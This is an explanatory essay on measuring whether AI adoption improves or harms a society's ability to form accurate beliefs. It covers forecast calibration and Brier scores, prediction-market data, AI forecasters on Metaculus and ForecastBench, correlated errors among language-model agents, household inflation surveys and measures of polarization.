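# Measuring how AI adoption changes a society's ability to form accurate beliefs

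## What epistemic health means and how a change in it could be shown

Epistemic health is a society's ability to form accurate beliefs, correct errors and trust sources that deserve it. Researchers have long studied parts of it, such as how well people forecast events, how far political camps disagree about facts, and which news outlets people believe. The subject became more urgent after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text). People now ask such systems questions they used to take to a search engine, a newspaper or a colleague.

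*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper et al., 2026), a survey by thirty researchers, describes three ways in which AI could do damage. It can persuade and manipulate people, it can take over thinking that people then stop practising, and AI systems and people can draw on each other's output until the range of ideas in circulation narrows. The researchers think AI could also improve collective reasoning to an unprecedented degree, though not by default. Finding out which of these is happening requires measurement, and it is not obvious what to measure.

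### Individuals, populations and institutions

Nobody can check most of what they believe, because no one has the time, ability or means to master every subject. Everyone therefore depends on scientists, journalists and other people who know more. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from this old point in the philosophy of knowledge. *Technohybridism* (2026) takes up a further consequence drawn by the philosopher Neil Levy, that many bad beliefs are rational responses to a bad environment. For example, a careful reader in a town whose only newspaper is wrong will end up wrong, and a quiz would reveal the reader's error but not that the newspaper caused it.

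Epistemic health can be measured on at least three levels. The first is the individual, meaning whether a person's beliefs are true and whether their confidence matches their knowledge. The second is the distribution of beliefs across a population, including how far apart groups are and whether people make the same mistakes or different ones. The third is the institutions and sources that supply information, such as newspapers, encyclopedias, scientific journals and courts. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, treats knowledge as a collective project in which individuals borrow part of their justification from shared standards. On that view, institutions are part of what a society knows and are worth measuring in their own right. Labarre (2025), in *Epistemic Vulnerability*, built an index at this third level that describes whole news environments.

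These levels can move in opposite directions. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 98 percent of the time because the mistakes mostly cancel. If they all instead copy the answer of the same chatbot, which is right 80 percent of the time, each person's accuracy rises from 60 to 80 percent, but the majority's falls from 98 to 80 because everyone is wrong whenever the chatbot is. If they also stop buying the local newspaper and it closes, the third level falls too, but quizzing the 101 people would not reveal this until the chatbot ran short of fresh reporting.

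The example assumes that everyone copies, but in real cases not everyone does. In an experiment on cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer* (2025) compared participants who had AI help while diagnosing with participants who had none. The help raised individual accuracy and made the remaining mistakes more varied. A score for shared errors was 25.7 with AI and 47.1 without it, and pooling the diagnoses improved accuracy more with AI than without. A plausible reason is that the AI removed mistakes that many people shared. Whether a common tool harms a group's pooled judgment therefore depends on whether the errors it introduces are more alike than the errors people make on their own.

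Science offers a similar pair of cases. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million research papers. According to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*, scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63 percent and engagement between scientists fell by 22 percent. Ambitious scientists may adopt AI sooner, so the difference in output may not all be due to AI. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, spread attention out. Basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent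 relative to proteins that already had one.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how a gain for individuals could cause a loss for the collective. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a whole community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. When people put effort into learning about their own case, they also add a little to the shared knowledge. Once an AI system starts giving accurate personal advice, people study less and each makes better decisions than before, but they add less to the shared knowledge. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort readily enough, the shared knowledge eventually falls to zero, even though the personal advice remains excellent.

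This is theory, so it doesn't estimate how large the effect is or whether it has begun. The result also depends on the assumption that new general knowledge comes from human effort. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some of this knowledge, the stock still shrinks, but not to zero, and how far it shrinks would depend on how well AI-generated knowledge substitutes for human knowledge. Still, the model implies that a study of individual decisions in the first years of AI use could record a real improvement while the collective stock of knowledge was shrinking.

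### Why before and after are not enough

To say that AI changed any of these levels, a researcher needs a baseline, a counterfactual and a record of exposure. A baseline is a measurement taken before people were exposed to the AI system under study. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same people or places without that system. Nobody can observe it, so researchers usually estimate it from a comparison group that lived through the same events without the AI.

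Suppose 40 percent of a country's adults know the rough rate of inflation before a chatbot goes on sale, and 46 percent know it a year later. The share rose six points, but prices were in the news all year, and in a similar neighbouring country without the chatbot it rose eight points, from 40 to 48 percent. If both countries would have seen the same rise without the chatbot, the chatbot lowered the share by two points.

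Evaluators of government policy have long faced this problem. The UK government's guidance *Quality in policy impact evaluation (QPIE)*, updated in May 2026, ranks before-and-after designs with no comparison group lowest. Its running example is a leaflet campaign to cut household energy use. Comparing meter readings from before and after the leaflets cannot separate their effect from that of the weather, a recession or a media campaign. The guidance allows an exception where only the policy could plausibly have changed the outcome, but adds that social systems are rarely that simple.

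According to the same guidance, an evaluation is more feasible when the cause is directly linked to the outcome, the effect is large and arrives quickly, and the start is phased across areas. Most worries about AI and public knowledge involve the conditions it lists as making evaluation harder: a distant link with many other influences, a small effect that builds up slowly, and a simultaneous nationwide launch. ChatGPT reached much of the world at once, and elections, wars, pandemics and changes in social media also affect the outcomes being measured.

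A simple before-and-after comparison can easily mislead. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that forecasts on the prediction platform Metaculus moved towards language models' answers after ChatGPT's launch, but a general movement towards the true outcomes accounted for the shift. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence from the models of the size it estimated.

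Exposure to AI can mean that a person has access to an AI system, uses one, or encounters AI-made material elsewhere. The third kind is already common. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9 percent of newly published US news articles, so someone who has never used a chatbot may still read AI-written text. This blurs any comparison between users and non-users, which is already weak because people who choose a new tool differ from people who do not.

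### What researchers had measured by 2025

In *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025) assessed how much of this work existed. The paper came out of a workshop of sixteen investigators of AI abuse and specialists in measuring change, held at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Before the workshop, the organisers reviewed 86 articles and reports from 2019 to 2024 on the harms of generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) to the information environment. The fear that it would undermine democratic decisions appeared in just over a third of these, and the fear that it would reduce trust in institutions appeared in a little over a fifth.

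Nine of the 86 publications claimed to measure an impact. They used surveys or experiments to find out whether people could tell AI content from human content, whether they trusted their own ability to do so, or whether AI content affected their memory. All nine were one-off studies on narrow topics, and the Carnegie paper classes them all as lab experiments. Two other publications only suggested ways to measure effects on a society: following levels of trust over time, tracking how much synthetic content circulates, or studying the aftermath of natural experiments such as sudden policy changes. The nine studies looked at the first level, and mostly at one skill within it, recognizing AI content. Someone who lacks that skill can still hold accurate beliefs if the AI content they read is accurate.

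The first of the workshop's four questions for any serious study is how researchers will know that AI produced a given piece of content. Six of the seven scenarios that the participants worked through depended on knowing this, and existing detectors and watermarks are unreliable. This is less of a problem when researchers are studying the effects of access to an AI product, because a hospital or a company can log who had the tool and when.

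Showing a change also requires a baseline, a record of earlier levels to compare against. Online fraud has one because stolen money leaves records, but past covert influence campaigns are documented mostly in scattered case studies. Some questions require two baselines. To test whether fabricated academic articles are eroding trust in science, a researcher would need past rates of rejection and retraction, and also a long-running poll of what people think of scientific articles, because those rates alone wouldn't show whether the public had noticed.

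The remaining two questions are how complex the system is and what else influences it. Hospitals and courts are fairly controlled and keep records, while a democracy is neither contained nor well understood. Even a narrow outcome, such as whether people evacuate before a disaster, has many causes. Some people stay because the order never reached them, they cannot afford to leave, or they have pets, and a false AI-written post would be one more influence among these.

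Lai and colleagues recommend breaking large fears into small measurable ones, for instance by counting voters who missed an election because of false AI-generated information about polling places. This is a good way to get credible answers, but answers about polling places, scams and hospital notes do not combine into an answer about a society, especially if the levels can move in opposite directions.

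### Proposals for measuring collective effects

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, write about what they call epistemic AI agents, systems that pursue knowledge-related goals without constant human direction and change the shared information environment in the process. They propose three kinds of study to measure effects on that environment. Before release, developers could run a simulated social network of AI agents and check, for example, whether the network detects and corrects an attempt to delete the evidence of a historical event. After release, researchers could follow users over long periods. They could also use real-world data to see how a new agent affects the health of knowledge repositories.

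Of these approaches, only the simulation can identify potential harm in advance. It also tests error correction, which most measures leave out. But its results hold for simulated agents, and researchers would still have to show that people behave the same way. The long-term and observational studies examine real people and repositories, but it is hard to establish the counterfactual, or what would have happened without AI adoption.

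Marchal and colleagues note that the loss of skills through reliance on AI may take years to show, and that the technology changes so fast that a long study may describe a system nobody uses any more. They also call quantifying collective epistemic health "an open problem". Part of the difficulty is deciding what to measure, because societies do not agree on what they want from their knowledge. One ideal is a common stock of verified facts, and another is a fair hearing for different traditions of knowledge. An index that rewards convergence on one set of sources would fit the first ideal, but it might record an improvement where people who hold the second would see a failure.

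### Five tests for a measure

No existing measure captures epistemic health whole, so the practical question is what each partial measure is good for. Five tests help to decide.

1. Does it track accuracy? Many convenient measures do not. In the experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to mostly wrong AI advice almost stopped admitting ignorance. They answered more questions and got fewer right, so a count of answers would have shown progress. Agreement is no safer. As *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes, people who see each other's estimates drift towards the common values, and a biased crowd can close ranks around a number far from the truth. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed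 four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of such influence depends on the structure of the network together with the estimates people start from. Less disagreement can therefore be good or bad news.

One objection to giving accuracy this priority comes from *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues that fluent answers, even correct ones, can replace justified belief because the user receives a finished product and skips the checking. This is a reason to measure error correction as well, but a measure that rises while people's beliefs become less accurate is still not a valid measure of epistemic health.

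2. Is there a ground truth? Somebody must be able to establish the right answer independently of the people under study. A forecast about an election has one as soon as officials count the votes. Trust in newspapers has none until someone rates the newspapers' reliability, and readers may dispute the rating. How warmly one party's voters feel towards the other's has no right answer at all.

3. Does a comparable series exist from before AI? The same question, put to the same kind of people in the same way, needs to reach back past the exposure, preferably over several years, so that an existing trend does not pass for an effect of AI.

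4. Can researchers link it to AI exposure? They need to know who had the AI system and when, in units that match the measure. A yearly national index can have a splendid history and still fail here, because one figure per country per year cannot separate a worldwide launch from everything else that happened that year. A randomized experiment has the opposite profile, with clear exposure, a short life and a few hundred or thousand people.

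5. Does it keep its meaning once AI is in use? An online quiz measured what people knew as long as they answered from memory; once respondents consult a chatbot, the score partly measures the chatbot. A fall in visits to an encyclopedia used to suggest that fewer people were reading its contents, and now they may be reading them second-hand in an AI answer. Counts of sources have the same weakness. Ten websites with ten owners were once a rough sign of ten separate attempts to find something out, but if one model writes all ten, the count stays at ten while the number of independent checks on an error drops towards one.

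## Calibration and accuracy of public forecasts

Forecasts do well on two of these tests, because they can be checked against what happened and forecasting platforms keep dated records of what people predicted. Changes in forecasting scores are harder to interpret. Scores can improve because people got better at forecasting, because the questions got easier, or because AI systems now make some of the forecasts.

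### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability they state. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. In a city where it rains on half of all days, someone who forecasts a 50 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

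The Brier score, a fuller measure of accuracy, is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70 percent scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

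Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate reliability and resolution, a researcher first groups the forecasts by stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between the probability stated in each group and the share of that group's events that happened. Despite the name, a high value means poor calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the base rate, which is the share of all events that happened. It is high when the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, so it depends only on the events.

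Suppose it rains on 50 days out of 100. A forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of rain on 50 of the days, and it rains on 40 of them. The forecaster gives a 20 percent chance on the other 50, and it rains on 10. Reliability is 0, resolution is 0.3² = 0.09 and uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. A more timid forecaster might sort the days the same way but give chances of 60 and 40 percent. Resolution would still be 0.09, but reliability would be 0.2² = 0.04 and the score 0.20. Both forecasters are equally good at identifying the days when rain is likely, but anyone who took the timid forecaster's numbers literally would underestimate the chance of rain on those days and overestimate it on the others.

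### Why yearly scores are not comparable

Suppose a forecaster knows only how often events of a certain kind happen and always states that base rate. The reliability and resolution terms are both zero, so the score equals the uncertainty term. If half of the events happen, the score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a tenth of them happen, it is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is almost two-thirds lower although the forecaster is no more skilled. That score is also better than the 0.16 of the good rain forecaster, who had harder questions.

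A platform's yearly average has the same weakness. If the staff add many questions about long shots, such as whether each of twenty minor candidates will win an election, the average will improve without anyone forecasting better.

One common correction divides the Brier score by the uncertainty term and subtracts the result from 1. The base-rate forecaster then gets 0 in both cases, and the good rain forecaster gets 1 − 0.16/0.25 = 0.36. This corrects for the base rate but not for the horizon (how far ahead the forecast looks). Rain tomorrow and rain on a particular day next spring may have the same base rate, but tomorrow's rain is much easier to forecast.

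A fair comparison of forecast accuracy in 2021 and 2026 needs questions of the same type and difficulty, and forecasts made equally far ahead. A platform could repeat a fixed set of questions, such as whether unemployment will rise next month, and score the forecasts made 30 days before each answer comes out. Difficulty would still vary somewhat, because the same question about inflation was much harder in 2021 than in 2019.

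When two groups have answered different questions, statisticians can estimate how hard each question was and adjust the scores. The Forecasting Research Institute does this for ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the original superforecasters and the newest models answered none of the same questions. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. It also cautioned that the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and that the statistical adjustment grows less reliable over time. The comparison is good evidence of progress in AI, but it can't show whether human forecasters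 have become better or worse since 2024.

### How calibration varies on Kalshi and Polymarket

On the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Newspapers often report a price of 62 cents as a 62 percent chance. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) tested this interpretation on 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts, up to the end of 2025. The study divided Kalshi's trades by subject, time left until the contract closed, and trade size.

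For each group of trades, Le estimated a slope relating prices to outcomes. Apart from any general tilt towards yes or no, raising the odds implied by the price to the power of the slope gives the odds at which the events happened. A slope of 1 means prices were well calibrated, a slope above 1 means they were too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means they were too extreme.

For political contracts on Kalshi about a week before the outcome, the calibration slope was 1.83. A price of 70 cents implies odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 2.33. Raising those odds to the power of 1.83 gives about 4.7, or a probability of roughly 83 percent. Political favourites therefore won considerably more often than their prices implied.

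Le also calculated the components of the Brier score for each subject on Kalshi. In the table below, calibration error is the average gap between price and observed frequency, and the uncertainty column can be calculated from the others.

| Subject | Calibration error | Brier score | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.024 | 0.147 | 0.242 |
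| Finance | 0.016 | 0.156 | 0.000 | 0.083 | 0.239 |
| Entertainment | 0.022 | 0.160 | 0.001 | 0.087 | 0.246 |
| Weather | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.000 | 0.057 | 0.229 |
| Crypto | 0.007 | 0.174 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.247 |
| Sports | 0.008 | 0.185 | 0.000 | 0.063 | 0.248 |

Prices for political events had the best Brier score but by far the worst calibration. They separated likely events from unlikely ones well enough to make up for being too close to 50%. Sports prices were almost perfectly calibrated but much less informative, presumably because games are hard to predict.

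These differences mean that a change in what people trade can be mistaken for a change in skill. If half of a platform's volume is in politics and half in sports, these figures give an average Brier score of 0.152. If the share of politics falls to a quarter, the average worsens to 0.169, even though prices in both subjects are as accurate as before. This can also happen within a subject. The slope for politics dropped to 0.93 one to three hours before closing, and Le traced the drop to an unusual mix of contracts, in which those about the Trump administration made up 63 percent of trades.

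Calibration also depends on how far ahead the forecast is made. Across Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 more than a month ahead. Weather prices were too extreme in the last hour (0.69) but too close to 50% more than a month ahead (1.37). Sports prices were close to calibrated in the final two days, but their slope reached 1.74 more than a month ahead.

The result on trade size is less certain. In political contracts on Kalshi, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100, so prices were more compressed in the large trades. The average gap in slope at equal horizons was 0.53, with a 95 percent interval of 0.12 to 1.80 after allowing for dependence between trades on the same event. The corresponding gap on Polymarket could be zero, and sports contracts on Kalshi showed no clear gap. Le describes the pattern without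 claiming to know its cause.

Subject, horizon and size together account for 87 percent of the variation in Kalshi's calibration slopes, but a model with this many parameters would account for about a third of the variation even if the slopes were shuffled at random. Le estimates that roughly half of the raw variation is noise. The result for politics is better supported because it also appears on Polymarket, where the average slope for politics was 1.45. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) summarizes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that similarly found good calibration overall but systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, using about one million questions and contracts from four platforms.

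These market records provide only a short baseline for measuring the effects of AI. Le's Kalshi data begin in July 2021, only 17 months before ChatGPT's launch, and the Polymarket data begin in March 2023, after the launch. Both markets also grew and changed their mix of contracts as AI use spread. Metaculus, which opened in 2015, has a longer record.

### What happens when AI forecasters join

Metaculus also runs an unusually clean comparison between people and AI, which Wilson (2026) describes in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. Metaculus selects ten professional forecasters for their track record to answer some of the same questions as the bots, and hides their answers so that the bots cannot copy them. The ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions form a team. On a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

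The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. Zero means a draw, and a negative score means the professionals did better. Because both teams answer the same questions, a season of easy questions doesn't favour either team.

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots scored −20.03 against the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the true outcome 57 percent when the professionals give it 70. The score had risen to −1.25 by spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the most recent season, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). When Wilson ranked people and bots together, individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

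Metaculus also publishes a community prediction, which on yes-or-no questions is a median of all users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. It has ranked in the top ten of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a Metaculus chart on which general-purpose models had come close to the community prediction's accuracy by May 2026 but were still far less accurate than the professional forecasters.

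Specialized bots, which combine general-purpose models with software for research and forecasting, are further ahead. They held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for both people and bots, on August 20, 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), whose author works with one of the competing companies. By November, Alexander (2026) had concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialized bots.

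When accurate AI forecasters join a platform, its average accuracy can rise even if its human members don't improve. Suppose 100 people have an average Brier score of 0.20, and 25 bots with an average of 0.12 join them. The average for all 125 accounts falls to 0.184, an 8 percent improvement, while the human average is still 0.20. If the weakest human forecasters then leave, the human average improves too, even if none of the remaining people forecast any better than before.

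In a market, the change comes through prices. The founder of a forecasting startup told Alexander of an AI that had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. A trader can make money by buying contracts that are too cheap and selling ones that are too expensive, and such trades tend to push prices towards the right values. The founder didn't expect to repeat this because the easy profits were gone. If the story is true, Kalshi's prices probably became more accurate, and the people on the other side of those trades mainly lost money.

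Researchers can partly address this by scoring human accounts separately and following the same people over several years. This is feasible where a platform labels its bots, as Metaculus does in its bot tournaments, but harder on Polymarket, where people can trade through pseudonymous wallets. Labels also don't show whether a person has copied a chatbot's answer. Spiro looked for signs of such copying on Metaculus, but the test was too weak to be conclusive.

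AI systems may be copying too. On some ForecastBench questions, the forecaster receives the current price from a prediction market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analysed the 527 forecasters on the benchmark as of August 11, 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they had received, and none did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. A system that repeated the price would have outscored most of them. Adding a thousand such systems to a platform would increase the number of forecasts without adding any information.

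### Ten agents worth 1.4 forecasters

Forecasters who never see each other's answers can still make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a small artificial market in which ten AI agents bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. All ten ran the same language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had gone through preference training, a kind of fine-tuning that pushes a model towards answers that raters prefer. The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so when one agent was wrong, the others usually were too.

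The researchers convert this correlation into an effective number of independent forecasters. Suppose each of N forecasters makes errors with variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, divided by N²:

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

For n independent forecasters, the variance of the average error is σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

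n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten agents with a correlation (ρ) of 0.70 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because this number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.43 here. This matches the experiment, in which accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 percent whether the market had 5 agents or 40, while a single agent got 70.2 percent.

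Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training. In a larger model with 70 billion parameters, the correlation rose from 0.47 before this training to 0.75 after it, which reduced the value of ten copies from 1.9 independent forecasters to 1.3. The training also raised the model's accuracy from 68 to 78 percent, so each agent improved, but a crowd's advantage over one agent shrank. Mixing models from different developers lowered the correlation to about 0.40, making ten agents worth about 2.2 independent forecasters.

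The figure of 1.4 does not apply directly to Kalshi or Metaculus. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had known answers, whereas real bots forecast future events and use different models and research methods. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that the focus on misconceptions may inflate the correlation. The formula also only approximates how a market combines bets. Wilson's summer results are consistent with correlation among the bots, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the team of ten. But the larger team also included weaker bots, which could explain the drop without any correlation.

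Human errors are also correlated, so the effect on a platform depends on how bots compare with people. If the correlation between people's errors is 0.1 (an invented figure), 100 people are equivalent to 100/10.9, or about 9, independent forecasters, while 100 bots with a correlation of 0.7 are equivalent to 1.4. For the bots' average to be as good as the people's, each bot's error variance would have to be less than a sixth of each person's. Very good bots might achieve that, but when they were wrong, there would be few dissenting forecasts to indicate a possible error.

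### From a platform to a society

Even if a researcher solved all of these problems and showed that the human forecasters on a platform improved after they began using AI, that would not by itself show that society had improved. People choose to join forecasting platforms, and those who do probably enjoy forecasting, follow the news and try new tools early. AI might help them by speeding up research they would have done anyway, a benefit that someone who never checks a prediction would not get. Alternatively, AI might help beginners most and experts hardly at all. Data from the platform can't be used to distinguish between these possibilities because they cover only the people who joined.

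Market prices are further from measuring the beliefs of a whole population, because they give more weight to people who trade more. In Le's data, trades of more than 10,000 contracts were 0.15 percent of all trades but about 15 percent of the volume. Weighting political trades by size also made the calibration slope worse by 0.33 on average. A few large traders who were wrong could make prices badly calibrated even if most people were well informed, and a few well-informed traders could make prices very accurate even if the rest of society ignored the market.

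It makes more sense to treat a forecasting platform as a supplier of information, like a newspaper or a statistical office. Its accuracy shows how good the available forecasts are, but not whether people look at them or believe them. Alexander is pessimistic about that, having seen people with AI at hand repeat claims that it would have quickly corrected if asked.

### Household inflation expectations

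Surveys of household inflation expectations come closer to measuring a population, because researchers seek out respondents instead of waiting for enthusiasts to sign up. The University of Michigan has asked a national sample of Americans every month since 1978 how much they expect prices to change over the next twelve months. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has run a similar monthly survey since 2013, and the Bank of England a quarterly one since 1999. Official statistics later show how much prices changed, so researchers can check the accuracy of these forecasts and compare it with a baseline from long before ChatGPT.

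Respondents to the Michigan question give a single number, so a researcher can calculate the size of their error but not their calibration. The New York Fed also asks people for the probability that inflation will fall within various ranges, which lets a researcher test calibration. Respondents stay in the New York survey for up to a year, so in principle a researcher could compare the same person's forecasts before and after they start using AI.

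Researchers can also use the survey data to separate individual from collective error. The average squared error of individual answers equals the squared error of the average answer plus the variance of the answers. Suppose inflation turns out to be 3 percent, households expected 5 percent on average, and the variance of their answers was 16. The average individual squared error is 4 + 16 = 20. If everyone had instead repeated a chatbot's forecast of 6 percent, the average individual squared error would have fallen from 20 to 9, but the squared error of the average answer would have risen from 4 to 9. Researchers should therefore report both the individual and the collective error.

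Forecast accuracy can change because outcomes become easier or harder to predict, even if AI has no effect. In June 2021, the median American in the Michigan survey expected prices to rise by 4.2 percent over the following year, and they rose by 9.1 percent. In June 2022, the median forecast was 5.3 percent, and prices rose by 3.0 percent. The error shrank from 4.9 points to 2.3, a larger improvement than most people would expect from any new technology, but ChatGPT could not have caused it because households made both forecasts before its release.

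One remedy is to compare households with professional economists who forecast inflation over the same period. An unforeseen energy shock would make both groups less accurate, so the gap between them should depend less on how hard the year was to forecast. The gap is still an imperfect measure of AI's effect on households, because economists use AI too. Another option is to compare households that use AI with households that don't, using forecasts of the same number made in the same month. Both groups then face the same difficulty, but the people who chose to use AI may have been better informed to begin with.

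Even a monthly survey of thousands of people can provide few outcomes for measuring calibration, because all respondents forecast the same national inflation figure and the twelve-month periods covered by consecutive surveys overlap almost entirely. By late 2026, the forecasts made since ChatGPT's launch covered fewer than four separate years of inflation. Estimating a whole population's calibration requires many more outcomes, preferably on several subjects, since someone who watches grocery prices closely may know little about unemployment or crime.

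The Michigan researchers also moved their interviews from the telephone to the web during 2024, while AI use was spreading quickly. A person filling in a web form can pause to look up a forecast or ask a chatbot, which is difficult during a phone call. The New York survey has been online from the start, so a break that appeared only in the Michigan data would point to the new method rather than a change in what households know.

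## Polarization and accuracy of beliefs

A national average can hide a divide. If half of a country's households expect inflation of 1 percent, the other half expect 5 percent, and prices then rise by 3 percent, the average forecast was exactly right although every household was wrong. Surveys often find such divides between political parties. Polarization and error can move in opposite directions, so growing polarization doesn't by itself show that a society is losing touch with the facts, though people often treat it as a sign of that.

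### Three kinds of polarization

Factual polarization is the distance between groups in what they believe about facts, such as how many people are unemployed. Ideological polarization is the distance between their policy positions, such as whether to raise taxes. Affective polarization is the difference between how people feel about their own side and how they feel about the other.

The simplest formula works for both facts and policies:

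gap = |mean answer of group A − mean answer of group B|

*Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study, defines opinion polarization as the difference between two groups' average opinions. If Democrats give a proposal an average of 7 out of 10 and Republicans give it 3, polarization is 4. Researchers have to choose the groups in advance, so a comparison of parties misses divisions that cut across party lines. The gap can also grow without anyone changing their mind about the proposal, if people who disagree with their party switch to the other one.

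The spread of beliefs can be measured without dividing people into groups, usually by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or its square root, the standard deviation. But very different populations can have the same variance. If a population is split into two camps, with half answering 3 and half answering 7, everyone is 2 points from the mean and the variance is 4. The variance is also 4 (0.16 × 25) in a population with a large centre and small fringes, where 84 percent answer 5, 8 percent answer 0 and 8 percent answer 10.

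To distinguish these cases, researchers measure bimodality, the degree to which answers cluster around two separate values. *Quantifying Polarization* (2025) cites a review that identified nine types of polarization and called bimodality probably the most common measure in political research. One version is:

bimodality coefficient = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided the answers are. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The population with two camps has a coefficient of 1, the maximum, and the one with a large centre has a coefficient of 0.16. But a population in which half answer 4.9 and half answer 5.1 also has a coefficient of 1, because the coefficient does not depend on how far apart the camps are.

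For affective polarization, surveys use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

affective polarization = average of (rating of own party − rating of other party)

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a discussion event held in 2019. Before the event, the Democrats taking part rated their own party 71 on average and the Republican Party 19, a difference of about 52 points.

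This difference can shrink because people like the other side more or because they like their own side less. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 American adults talk with a chatbot that played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. Compared with a chatbot that played an agreeing member of the participant's own party, one that played an agreeing member of the other party reduced affective polarization by 5.3 points, mostly because participants felt warmer towards the other party. One that played a disagreeing member of their own party reduced it by 3.1 points, mostly because participants felt colder towards their own party. Participants' positions on the issue did not become measurably more moderate or more extreme, and the effects on their feelings had faded a month later.

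A study that finds a change in one kind of polarization therefore hasn't necessarily found a change in the others. *Political polarization and mental wellbeing* (2026) also points out that studies are hard to compare because they use different measures.

### Does a wider gap mean more error?

One argument that rising polarization means falling epistemic health starts from the premise that a factual question has one right answer, so two groups that give different answers can't both be right. The further apart they are, the more error there must be. According to this argument, if the groups are drifting apart, society must be getting worse at forming accurate beliefs. *The Implications of Epistemic Polarization and Factual Relativism* (2025) treats opposing factual beliefs as part of a wider epistemic crisis, in which attacks on the news media, science and the courts may also weaken democracy.

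The premise that there is one right answer applies only to facts. Two groups that disagree about giving every adult $1,000 a month may want different things. But some policy disputes rest on facts. In an experiment on income differences, immigration, climate change and defence spending, *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans* (2023) found that the parties were at least as divided about the present state of these issues as about their ideals for the future. A researcher with data only on policy positions or feelings can't tell how much of the divide comes from factual error.

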